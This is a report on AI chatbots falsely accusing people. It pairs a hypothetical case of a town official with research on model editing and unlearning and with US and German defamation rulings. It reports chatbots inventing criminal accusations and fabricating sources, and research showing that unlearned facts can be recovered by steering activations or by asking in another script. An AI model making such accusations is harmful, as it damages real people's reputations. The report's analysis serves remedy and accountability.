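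Editing a model works much less well in realistic use than early tests suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that models had answered wrongly. The edited Llama 2 model answered 38.5% of them correctly, compared with about 96% in earlier research. The earlier tests fed the model the correct words as it wrote and cut off its answer at the length of the correct one. A model could therefore pass even if it would have added something false without the cutoff, which would be a serious flaw in an answer about Marsh.

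Across three models, the average success rate of model edits was 39% on the original questions and 35% on reworded ones. It fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits, which is a problem for a company that receives complaints every day. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that every method did much worse when the researchers turned the edited fact into a true-or-false question, which is how voters often ask about rumours.

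Later training can also undo an edit. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited older open-weight models and then trained them further on unrelated tasks. In one setting, the share of successful edits fell from 93% to 50%, although in a few settings it barely changed. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edits can be lost this way because a model learns an ordinary fact from many differently worded texts, while an edit often relies on one wording and changes only a few layers. If a company trains its next model from scratch, that model will not contain the edit.

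Making a model unlearn a fact in one language often fails to remove it in others. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models invented facts, made them unlearn the facts in one language, and then tested them in up to 173 other combinations of language and script. They counted a fact as removed from a language if unlearning reversed at least 90% of the access gained through training. Depending on the method, unlearning met that threshold in only 18%, 30% or 71% of the other languages. The method that reached 71% overshot, making the facts less likely on average than in a model that had never learned them.

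A model can still give a removed fact when asked in a different alphabet. After researchers removed a fact using questions in Hindi written with Roman letters, the probability of the original answer fell from 54% to almost nothing. For questions in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 98% to 96%. Removing a fact in every language did more damage to other facts and to the model's writing, so a company can't simply repeat the process for each language.

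The information may also still be in the model after unlearning. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found that unlearning mostly affected the later stages of processing, where the model puts its answer into words. They recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model by adjusting each model's internal activity in a single direction while it answered.

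These experiments used fairly small open-weight models and neutral facts, so a leading company's private methods may work better. They also mostly replaced one short answer with another, such as the name of somebody's spouse, and none tested replacing a claim with "No reliable evidence supports this." For now, a company should not rely on editing or unlearning alone to protect an official.

### A retest for Lena Marsh

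To retest its repair, the company writes 20 phrasings and asks each one 10 times in new conversations, giving 200 answers.

| Kind of phrasing | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 4 | "Could you tell me whether Lena Marsh is corrupt?" |
| True or false | 3 | "True or false: Lena Marsh takes bribes" (an unproven claim) |
| Unsupported premise | 3 | "Why did Marsh take the money?" (nobody has shown that she did) |
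| Routine task | 4 | "Write a short introduction of Lena Marsh for a debate" |
| Office without a name | 2 | "Is the deputy mayor of Port Alder honest?" |
| Another language | 4 | The neutral question in Polish |

The routine tasks matter because *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), which tested eight models, found that they often failed to correct a false premise in an ordinary work request, even when they reliably corrected it in a direct question. The neutral questions should vary in form because Skow and colleagues found that questions with added modal verbs, such as "could", were the most likely to bring back unlearned facts.

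The company also needs control questions to check whether the repair has broken anything. It asks 50 questions about two other people named Lena Marsh and 50 about true findings (the harbour audit and the former harbourmaster's conviction). The table shows invented results for two possible repairs.

| Result | Before | After blocking her name | After removing the post and blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
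| Repeats the unproven accusation (of 200) | 64 | 8 | 3 |
| Correct about other people named Lena Marsh (of 50) | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| Correct about true findings (of 50) | 42 | 21 | 43 |

Blocking her name stops most of the accusations, but the filter misses eight that refer to "the deputy mayor". It also makes the chatbot useless to anyone asking about the other two women. Removing the pages does not have that side effect. Its three failures all come from one Polish question, which the engineers trace to a translated copy of the forum post. They remove the copy, run the whole test again and get no accusations in 200 answers.

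If the 200 answers were independent, the highest plausible remaining rate of false accusations would be 1.5% by the rule of three. But if answers to the same phrasing have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers provide only as much information as about 36 independent ones, and the limit is about 8%. If the phrasing completely determines the answer, there are only 20 independent results and the limit is about 14%. The company would therefore learn more from testing extra phrasings than from repeating the same ones.

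The test still shows that the repair worked, because 64 accusations could hardly have fallen to none by chance. That would be much less clear if the chatbot had made only two accusations in the first 200 answers. A system with an unchanged 1% error rate would produce 200 answers without a false accusation about 13% of the time, even if the answers were independent.

A pass applies only to the product, settings and languages that the company tested, on the day of the test. The model may still associate Marsh with bribery, and a pass is not evidence that she is honest. The false claims about Bernklau returned within days, so the company should repeat the test a week later. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

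### Copies that the repair cannot reach

Google could withdraw Gemma from its web tool after the false accusation against Senator Blackburn, but it could not recall copies that other people had downloaded. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Someone who has the corrected version may also be able to undo the correction, as Xiang and colleagues did when they recovered much of the unlearned knowledge in Gemma.

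Correcting a false claim in one company's chatbot may not correct it in other products built on the same model. OpenAI's European privacy policy does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, including those who use its developer interface. OpenAI also warns that removing information from ChatGPT does not remove it from search engines or other websites. Marsh may therefore have to send a notice to every company whose product repeats the unproven claim. An AI company could save her some of that work by passing confirmed corrections to its business customers, who could then test their own products.

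### What companies have been reported to do

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, with one news article per entry. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and sort them into categories. The model extracted no response from 29% of the entries, some of which did not describe an AI incident.

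Of the 6,893 entries that the researchers classified, 30% to 43% reported an investigation of the incident, depending on the database, and 34% to 45% reported court or regulatory action. Only about 20% to 25% reported a restriction on the system or its use. Explicit denial or avoidance appeared in 3% to 4%, but the researchers think the true share is higher because a company that stays silent seldom makes the news.

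These figures cover every kind of AI incident, from faulty chatbots to facial recognition, and they record the measures companies announced, not whether those measures worked. News reports also tend to favour lawsuits and miss engineering repairs that companies don't publicise. In a check of 375 statements extracted from the articles, 87% were faithful to the source, and most of the others had dropped a hedge or an attribution.

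Their one detailed defamation case concerns a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. The reported fix was to let ChatGPT search current news articles. They found no reported restriction of ChatGPT and no decision on the man's complaint to the data protection authority. In a more recent case, a false AI Overview that linked the musician Ashley MacIsaac to criminal offences no longer appears, according to Search Engine Journal. But he alleges in his lawsuit that he had already lost a concert because of it.

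### Reaching people who saw the false answer

Even a perfect repair does not help voters who have already read the unproven claim about Marsh. A company could search its stored conversations for the false sentence and add a correction to each one for the user to see on returning. Many users' conversations are still stored. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default and temporary chats for 72 hours. OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them and deletes temporary ones within 30 days.

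Neither company appears to offer such a correction service. Both list communicating with users as one of their uses of personal data, so the service would not be far from what they already do. But searching private conversations for an official's name would worry many people. A company could limit the search to the exact false claim and let software add the correction without any employee reading the chat. The correction would still not reach people who were signed out or who heard the story from someone else.

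A correction would probably undo only part of the damage. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson gave volunteers false negative information about a political candidate and corrected it immediately. The correction largely changed what they believed, but they still thought less of the candidate than people who had never seen the false information. A chatbot's correction would arrive days or weeks later, when a voter might already have repeated the story or voted.

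A correction can spread the accusation to people who never saw it, so the company should send it only to users who received the false answer, and word it without repeating the details: "An earlier answer in this chat made claims about Lena Marsh that no reliable source supports. The town's audit of harbour contracts found no wrongdoing."

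## Deciding whether the company is liable under United States law

Suppose Port Alder is an American town, and the chatbot keeps repeating the unproven claim about Lena Marsh after she complains. If she sues the company for defamation, the court will ask whether anyone else received the statement, whether a reasonable reader would take it as fact, whether the company was at fault, and whether she suffered harm. The company may also argue that Section 230 protects it.

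American courts have considered these questions in only a few AI cases.

| Case | Source of the false statements | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | ChatGPT | OpenAI won on summary judgment in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta (Delaware) | Meta AI | The parties settled in August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | AI Overview | Pending |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | Several Google AI tools | The judge refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026 |
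| Keene v. Google (Illinois) | AI Overviews | The judge let most of the suit continue in September 2026 |

These results come from different stages of a lawsuit. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a suit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Summary judgment comes after discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. The judge then decides whether the evidence leaves anything for a jury to decide. Only Walters's case reached summary judgment. Google has failed to end two suits early, but it has not lost either one.

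The conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Meta set no precedent because it settled. He filed it in April 2025, according to the Federalist Society's *When AI Defames*, and it ended that August, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. The aerospace educator whom Bing had confused with a convicted man sued Microsoft in Maryland, but that case went to private arbitration and is also unlikely to set a precedent.

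### Whether anyone else received the statement

OpenAI argued early in the Walters case that ChatGPT's output does not count as publication. The judge gave no reasons for refusing to dismiss the suit, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, and OpenAI later won on other grounds, so other companies can still make the argument.

A company has a better argument when the plaintiff typed the questions. Google told the Delaware court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named "a single person who was actually misled", as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. Google also argued in its motion that if Starbuck "elicited" the answers, this would "foreclose any claim for defamation", according to Mind Matters (2025), a commentary site, which objects that this blames people for asking the wrong question. Google is right about answers that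 only Starbuck saw, but its argument fails if a stranger asked an innocent question and got the same answer.

Starbuck's suit concerns 22 answers that Google's AI tools allegedly gave between 14 August and 17 October 2025. He alleges that the answers falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and Google has not contended that any of the accusations were true. To show that other people had received such answers, he cited his children, his colleagues and two unnamed people who had approached him about answers they got from Google's AI. He also cited an answer he had received from one of Google's AI tools, which stated that the tool had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

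Google replied that Starbuck could not accuse the AI of constantly making things up about him and then rely on this count of its users. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the opinion of 24 July, Judge Adams left that dispute for later. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed, and it was possible that the tool tracked its users and had counted them correctly. Adams then inferred that some of those users had received some of the 22 answers.

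That inference may satisfy Delaware's rule, but it is weak evidence. Even if 2.8 million people read something false about Starbuck, he could have been the only reader of the 22 answers in his suit. Adams acknowledged that proving that anyone else read them might be difficult, and Starbuck's lawyer accepted that the two unnamed people would eventually have to be identified and questioned. Google's stored conversations would be much better evidence than a chatbot's estimate of its audience.

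James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, has stronger evidence that other people saw the statements at issue. He alleges that family members, friends and acquaintances saw two false AI Overviews about him. His amended complaint names people who it says saw the same or similar results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Marsh is in a similar position because a voter showed her the false answer and could testify about it.

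### Whether a reasonable reader would take it as fact

The radio host Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because the only person who read the false statement about him had good reason to distrust it. That reader, the journalist Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT falsely stated that Walters, who was not a party to the lawsuit, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

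The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's answer as stating "actual facts". Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had a copy of the real complaint. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the document, and the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data. OpenAI had also warned him in its terms and several times on screen that answers could be wrong, and he had received "flat-out fictional responses" before. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

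Google wants courts to apply the same reasoning to ordinary searches. In January 2026 it told the judge in Keene's case that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Crowell's *Can AI Defame?*, an early law firm analysis, said more broadly that a defendant could argue that no reasonable person would treat generative AI's output as fact, because the technology is experimental and standard guidance tells people to verify what it produces.

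Judge Thomas Durkin was not persuaded. His ruling of 14 September 2026, which Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length, concerned four AI Overviews from May and June 2025. Three appeared when someone searched for Keene's net worth and one when someone asked whether he was still alive. Durkin let the claim continue over the three Overviews that falsely said Keene was serving a life sentence. Two of these said the sentence was without parole, one of them adding that he had murdered three women, and the other named the place. The claim over the fourth Overview, which said that Keene had been convicted of drug trafficking, failed, probably because he had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, though he later had the conviction expunged.

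Durkin distinguished a person who types a name into Google from a person who asks a chatbot to produce a piece of work and receives repeated signs that it is unreliable. The Google user wants information, and Google describes search as a way to "connect a user most efficiently to relevant and reliable information".

Google also argued that each Overview linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements, and that users could have checked it. Durkin replied that many readers would see no reason to click, because a link to a source makes a summary look as though somebody has already checked it. Pew's finding that users rarely click the links inside summaries supports him.

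Neither ruling against Google decides whether a clear warning would defeat a claim. Google said that all AI Overviews carry a notice that they "may include mistakes", but Keene's lawyer ran test searches and says no notice appeared. Durkin disregarded the notice because the parties disagreed about whether it was there. Adams did the same in Delaware because the record did not show which warnings had appeared to which users.

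When a court reaches the question, Google can point to Walters, where the warnings helped OpenAI win. But treating a general warning as enough would go too far. According to Eric Goldman's blog, it would end this whole category of lawsuits. A newspaper could hardly escape liability by printing "this newspaper may contain mistakes" on every page, because readers would still not know which sentence to doubt. The argument should also weaken as the systems improve. According to Inforrm, a media-law blog, people will trust AI answers more as they become more accurate, regardless of disclaimers. Readers can reasonably trust a system that they have found to be right nine times out of ten.

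The rules also vary by state. The Georgia court gave weight to the fact that Riehl did not believe the false answer. In Delaware, according to Adams, a plaintiff has to show only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that the reader believed it.

### Whether the company was careless

Private plaintiffs usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that the system would sometimes invent things. The court rejected this argument because it would replace negligence with strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every mistake however careful the company had been.

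The court's objection is sound, but a better-prepared plaintiff could answer it. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done or how OpenAI had fallen short of that. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut this. Another plaintiff's expert could name a specific safeguard, such as asking the model twice and withholding the answer if the two responses conflict, or comparing each accusation with the page cited for it. The expert could then show that the safeguard would have caught the false statement at a reasonable cost, and that the company did not use it.

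According to Eric Goldman's blog, if courts judged AI companies by the customs of their industry, a leading developer would nearly always meet the standard because it largely sets those customs, while a smaller company without its resources might not. Courts would also have to decide what the relevant industry is and whether a new safeguard that works better than the usual one should already be standard.

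Wolf River Electric's suit could let a court answer some of these questions, because a solar contractor has a better claim to be a private plaintiff than a national radio host. The company sued in a Minnesota state court on 11 March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The case then moved to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked for it to be returned to state court. In their 2026 alert, Quinn Emanuel still list the case as pending and treat it as a test of what happens when readers do not know that a statement is a hallucination.

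As a public official, Marsh must prove actual malice, not just negligence. Walters had to as well, because the court classed him as at least a limited-purpose public figure. This is someone who has taken a prominent part in a particular public debate and is treated as a public figure on that subject. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that he had chosen to join the debate over gun rights and could answer false statements on the radio, where he had a large audience. He could not show actual malice because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that Riehl would receive an answer that was probably false.

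### Whose state of mind counts

Crowell sets out the obvious defence to a claim of actual malice. If a hallucination does not result from human choice, no human knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

The defence works well the first time a system makes a particular false statement. It works less well later, because people at the company decide whether to keep the system running, act on complaints or block an answer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) argues that the relevant knowledge is the company's and not the AI's, which would make it irrelevant whether a language model can know anything.

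A company's knowledge still has to belong to particular people. Adams quoted a Delaware rule that actual malice must be "brought home" to the people in an organisation who are responsible for the publication. In an ordinary case, those people are not hard to identify. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, also had to plead and prove actual malice when he sued Fox News in the same court over statements unrelated to AI, according to the summary of Delaware Superior Court's *Gavin C. Newsom v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2026). But his lawyers can ask the network's hosts, producers and editors what they believed when the programme went out.

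At an AI company, the people who know that a claim is unsupported may not be the people responsible for the chatbot's answers. Suppose a lawyer at the company reads Marsh's notice and realises that the claim has no support, but cannot change the product. The engineers could block the answer in an hour, but nobody tells them about the notice. If a court requires one person to have both the doubts and control over the product, a large company could avoid liability because it is badly organised.

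Google made an argument of this kind in Starbuck's case, saying that his letters had reached its legal department and not the people responsible for the outputs. Judge Adams declined to dismiss the claim on that basis, reasoning that building and managing AI tools is a team effort and that, with so few precedents, it was too early to rule out the legal department as part of the responsible team. Discovery may show who at Google read the letters and what they could do about them.

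### How a specific notice changes the answer

Starbuck says he had been warning Google since December 2023, when he posted on X about false statements by Bard, a chatbot that Google later merged into Gemini. He tagged Google, its chief executive and a chief scientist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He posted again that month, and a senior director in Google's AI divisions then followed him on X. He sent written complaints on 31 July and 12 August 2025, both before the first of the 22 answers.

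A Google spokesperson told reporters that most of Starbuck's allegations concerned hallucinations by Bard that the company had dealt with in 2023, according to the ABA Journal. That may be true of the early posts, but all 22 answers in the suit date from 2025. Google made a better objection in court, where it argued that the complaint did not describe the contents of the two letters. Neither side had given the letters to the court. Google would have had little to act on if they contained only the claim that its AI was defaming Starbuck, but they would be serious evidence against it if they quoted the same false statements that its tools made a few days later.

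Adams considered it possible that the letters identified all 22 statements and reached the people responsible, and that those people could have acted but did not. That possibility was enough to meet Delaware's pleading standard, which Adams described as "minimal". Adams did not find that any of this happened, and wrote that the opinion conveys no agreement with Starbuck's allegations. Adams also took no position on whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it could.

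Keene describes his notices more precisely, saying that he complained on 27 May and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised each time and blamed its AI. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026, as Bot Mutiny describes it, alleges that an AI Overview repeated the false claim about a life sentence on 15 June 2026. It adds three statements from July and September 2026 that he disputes, including a description of him as a drug "kingpin". He also has to prove actual malice, because the case treats him as a limited public figure. As of the mid-October record, Google had not responded to the new complaint. If he can prove that Google admitted the error and then published the same false claim a year later, he will have a much better argument than Walters had.

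Knowing that a system makes mistakes is different from knowing about a particular mistake. In the invented retest of the chatbot's answers about Marsh, 64 of 200 repeated the unproven accusation before the repair. A company that has confirmed Marsh's complaint and left the chatbot unchanged is in much the same position as an editor who ships a newspaper knowing that the printing press has added a false accusation to a third of the copies. The editor does not know which readers will get the accusation, but does know that it is false. The company could say that it never expected any given answer to be false, since about two-thirds did not contain the accusation, but that uncertainty is only about which answers will repeat it.

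Courts have not yet adopted this reasoning, and even under it, not every repetition after a notice is malicious. The table shows how it might apply to Marsh.

| What happened after her notice | Evidence of actual malice |
|---|---|
| Engineers blocked the claim within two days, but it reappeared in Polish | Weak, because they tried to stop it |
| The company sent an automatic reply and nobody read the notice | Uncertain, because failing to investigate is not enough by itself |
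| An employee confirmed that the claim had no support, and a manager left it online for six months | Strong, because people with control had serious doubts and did nothing |

The uncertain case gives companies a bad incentive not to investigate complaints, because an employee who investigates one gains the knowledge that a plaintiff needs to prove. Marsh should make her notice specific. She should also ask for a reply that names the team handling the complaint, because she may later have to show who at the company knew.

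General warnings to users should not protect a company that has received such a notice. Google, again relying on Walters, argued in Delaware that its disclaimers "negate" an inference of malice. A disclaimer can show that a company is honest about errors it has not found, but it is a poor excuse for repeating an error that somebody has already reported.

### What a chatbot's confession proves

Starbuck also tried to prove actual malice with the AI's own statements, alleging that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives disagreed with, including him. Calvert (2026) calls this theory "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Judge Adams used the same word but let the theory proceed. He thought it possible that the tool could examine its own design and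 had reported it accurately, in which case Google would have acted deliberately.

The chatbot's confession is nearly worthless as evidence. A language model has no memory of the meetings in which its developers decided how to build it. A user who asks why Google designed the chatbot to harm conservatives is also asking a loaded question, which already contains most of the confession. The Volokh Conspiracy calls such admissions "red herrings" and doubts that they are evidence of the facts or the law at all.

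Either side could test whether the chatbot was deliberately biased against Starbuck by asking it the same leading questions about him, well-known progressives, and invented people. Suppose it produced confessions to a plot against Starbuck in 40 of 100 conversations and to a plot against an invented person in 38. Nobody can have engineered a bias against an invented person, so the confessions about Starbuck would be almost no evidence of a deliberate bias against him. The original conversation also matters because Google says the answers followed manipulative questions.

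A chatbot can report a few things about its own operation. The text it receives includes the company's instructions, so it may be able to repeat one. An answer that quoted an order to disparage Starbuck would be a useful lead that a court could compare with the company's records, but the records would then be the evidence. The same applies to the figure of 2,843,917 users, which the chatbot could report reliably only if Google had connected it to usage data.

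Adams's ruling can be defended, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit is not supposed to weigh evidence, and before discovery only Google knows how its product works. The notices alone might well have been enough to support the claim. But the ruling lets a plaintiff question a chatbot until it gives the answer they need, use that answer as an important allegation, and then demand internal documents. Federal courts require an allegation to be plausible, not just possible, so a federal judge could more easily reject one based on a chatbot's answers.

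Adams also counted the allegation that Google's AI invented its sources, since courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice. Applying that reasoning to AI also needs care, because a reporter who makes up a source knows it does not exist, while possibly nobody knows that a language model has made one up until a reader clicks the link.

### Whether there was harm

Walters could not rebut OpenAI's argument that the false statement had done him no harm, because he had conceded at his deposition that he suffered no actual damages. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. He could not get presumed damages either, because he had admitted that he was unharmed, and also because the statement involved a matter of public concern and he had not shown actual malice.

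Google argued in Delaware that Tennessee law required Starbuck to describe specific damage to his reputation, and that he had not done so. Adams replied that Tennessee also accepts emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck had described his fear that someone who believed the false accusations would attack him or his family, and said that police had recently arrested a person for threatening to kill him. Delaware law does not require proof of financial loss for certain kinds of defamatory statement, so the claim survived under either state's rules. Starbuck will still have to show that Google's false statements, and not his prominence as an activist, caused the distress.

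Wolf River has more concrete evidence. The company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had backed out after reading on Google that it had settled a government lawsuit over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed. Benesch, a law firm, recommends this kind of proof to plaintiffs, advising them to show that somebody saw the false statement, believed it and acted on it.

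The sum demanded in a complaint is an unreliable measure of the harm. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene's amended complaint demands at least $2.5 million in one place and what appears to be $250 million in another, without explaining the difference.

No American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot as of October 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The 2026 rulings for Starbuck and Keene allowed the suits to continue but awarded no damages.

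### Whether Section 230 applies

Section 230 protects online services only from liability for other people's content, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as a provider of it. Whether Section 230 protects the company therefore depends on who created the false part of the answer.

The company's best argument is that its summaries of retrieved pages do the same thing as the short extracts search engines have long shown, only more conveniently. Courts generally treat the page's author as the source of such extracts. The argument would be reasonable if the chatbot quoted the forum post about Marsh word for word, with a link, because the accusation would then be entirely the anonymous author's.

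But the company's own system added false statements to the draft answer about Marsh. No page said that "several sources" confirmed the unproven claim, or that auditors were investigating her personally. Keene's case is even clearer, because the Wikipedia page that Google cited did not contain the false claim about a life sentence. When a model invents an accusation without fetching anything, as Gemma did about Senator Blackburn, the company cannot name another author.

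Cases are harder when the model slightly changes what a source says. If a page says that a clerk "alleged" bribery without proof and the chatbot says that the clerk "revealed" it, nearly all the information comes from the page, but the chatbot has presented an unproven allegation as fact. It seems right to hold the company responsible for that change. The company could also argue that a user created the accusation by asking for a leaflet saying that Marsh takes bribes. That argument is fair if the chatbot only corrects the user's spelling, but not if it invents a witness and a date.

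The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. They are probably right about text that a model invents, but courts have not settled the question. The judgment in Walters rested on other grounds, and none of Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit relied on Section 230. Google may have left it out for tactical reasons, so the omission does not show that it has given up the defence.

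### If Lena Marsh sued

Marsh could probably prove publication, because the voter who showed her the answer can testify. She could more easily show that a reasonable reader would take the false claim as fact if it appeared above ordinary search results than if it appeared in a chat full of warnings. In either case, her claim would be weaker if the voter had been testing the chatbot for mistakes.

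She would also have to prove that the accusation is false, which is hard when it alleges a secret payment. She should therefore focus particularly on the claim that auditors were investigating her, because that claim makes the unproven accusation look official and the auditor's report disproves it.

Most of the dispute would be about actual malice. The official would very likely lose over the first false answer, since nobody at the company had heard of her. For answers given after her notice, she would need documents showing that a responsible person read the notice, seriously doubted the claim and left the chatbot unchanged. In Delaware she might reach discovery with less evidence, but at trial she would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

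A suit would also be slow and expensive. Walters sued in June 2023 and lost in May 2025, and an official could fight and lose an election in that time. OpenAI's defence team had at least six lawyers from three firms, according to Eric Goldman's blog. For most small-town officials, a precise notice is worth sending even if they never intend to sue. The company may correct the false answer within days, and if it ignores the notice, the notice becomes the official's best evidence in a suit.

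## Liability and data-protection rights outside the United States

In many other countries, Lena Marsh would not have to prove what anyone at the chatbot's company knew or believed. Several German courts have ordered AI companies to stop repeating false statements. European data-protection law also offers a remedy that does not depend on defamation.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I held Google directly responsible for two AI Overviews that falsely linked a publishing house and its subsidiary to scams (LG München I, 2026, 26 O 869/26). The case concerned the reputation rights that German law gives companies. An official would rely on the equivalent right for individuals.

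The false summaries appeared in January 2026 when someone searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Each summary began with "Yes" and then gave warning signs and advice for victims. Google's system had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. Both summaries cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

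The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used to complain again. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with one of the other companies.

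German courts treat a search engine that lists other people's pages as only an indirect contributor to any harm. It has to act only after receiving a specific notice of an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule covered its summaries and that the notices had not shown an obvious violation.

The court rejected the comparison with a list of links because the Overviews gave an answer with its own wording and structure. Above all, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including the false connection to the other companies. The court attributed the statements to Google because Google had introduced the AI and alone controlled its algorithms. Under this rule, the publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault.

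Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected search engines because people cannot use the internet without them, and because a search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews, since ordinary links already let people find pages and Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. They also reasoned that the publishers could not sue the cited websites over claims those sites had never made. If Google had to correct only obvious errors, nobody would be answerable for a false claim that took some work to disprove.

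At the hearing, Google argued that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement with more research does not normally excuse the speaker. German press law already holds publishers responsible for false headlines because many people read only the front page. The Overviews also made sense on their own and gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

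The ruling could also help officials when an AI system's accusation draws on something posted online. Google pointed to customer complaints on review sites, but the court held that Google had adopted their claims by writing its own statements from them. Because the claims damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough. On that reasoning, a company whose chatbot rewrote the anonymous forum post about Marsh would be responsible for the unproven claim, even though someone else made it first.

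The court classed some of the statements as opinions, which German law protects even when they are unreasonable. It still banned them because they rested on false factual claims. It also gave less weight to Google's interest in free expression because an opinion produced by an algorithm does not express anyone's conviction.

However, the court refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true and the publishers had not proved it false. The court also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw but that neither Overview stated. This second limit could matter to Marsh. A chatbot might say accurately that she oversees harbour contracts and that auditors examined those contracts, which could lead readers to suspect her. A German court would ban the implied accusation only if it was a factual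 claim that readers could hardly avoid inferring.

The court also left open whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, since these publishers had already complained twice. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that the duty to check after a complaint may matter more in practice than whose statement the summary was.

In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google said that Overviews "reflect the information that exists on the web" and that the overwhelming majority are accurate. That does not answer the court's main point, because the false connection appeared on none of the linked pages. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and planned to appeal. No court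 appears to have ruled on an appeal yet.

### Campact v. xAI

Eight months earlier, Hamburg's regional court had reached a similar result in much less detail. On 6 August 2025 Grok replied to a user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on public money. The list falsely included Campact, a German campaigning association. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, private donations fund it.

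In its order of 23 September 2025, LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited Grok's operator, xAI, from repeating the false statement. Because the statement, in context, damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true. xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing to show this, so the court treated the statement as false.

The court considered it irrelevant that an AI had written the post. Grok described its statements as based on facts, so users would give them more weight. xAI was responsible because it ran the Grok account and had adopted the statement by presenting it there.

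The Hamburg reasoning fits a public post better than a private conversation, because a company that publishes a reply under its own account resembles a newspaper printing an article. The chatbot that falsely accused Marsh answered one voter in a private window, so a court would have to decide whether the company also adopts an answer by presenting it there. The Munich reasoning covers that situation more easily because it depends on who composed the answer and controlled the system. It also addresses the special protection for search engines, which the Hamburg judges did not need to consider.

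The Munich ruling is better evidence than the Hamburg order of how a contested case would go, because Google argued its side at a hearing and the court answered its arguments point by point. The Hamburg order is only a few paragraphs long, and the court issued it without a hearing. Both are interim decisions, and heise online described the main proceedings against xAI as still pending.

### How other German courts have ruled

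The German case closest to Marsh's concerns a doctor who had been a professor and head physician at a university hospital. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, a colleague searched in August 2026 for the doctor's name and the German word for release from duties. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers than an Overview, falsely attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to the doctor.

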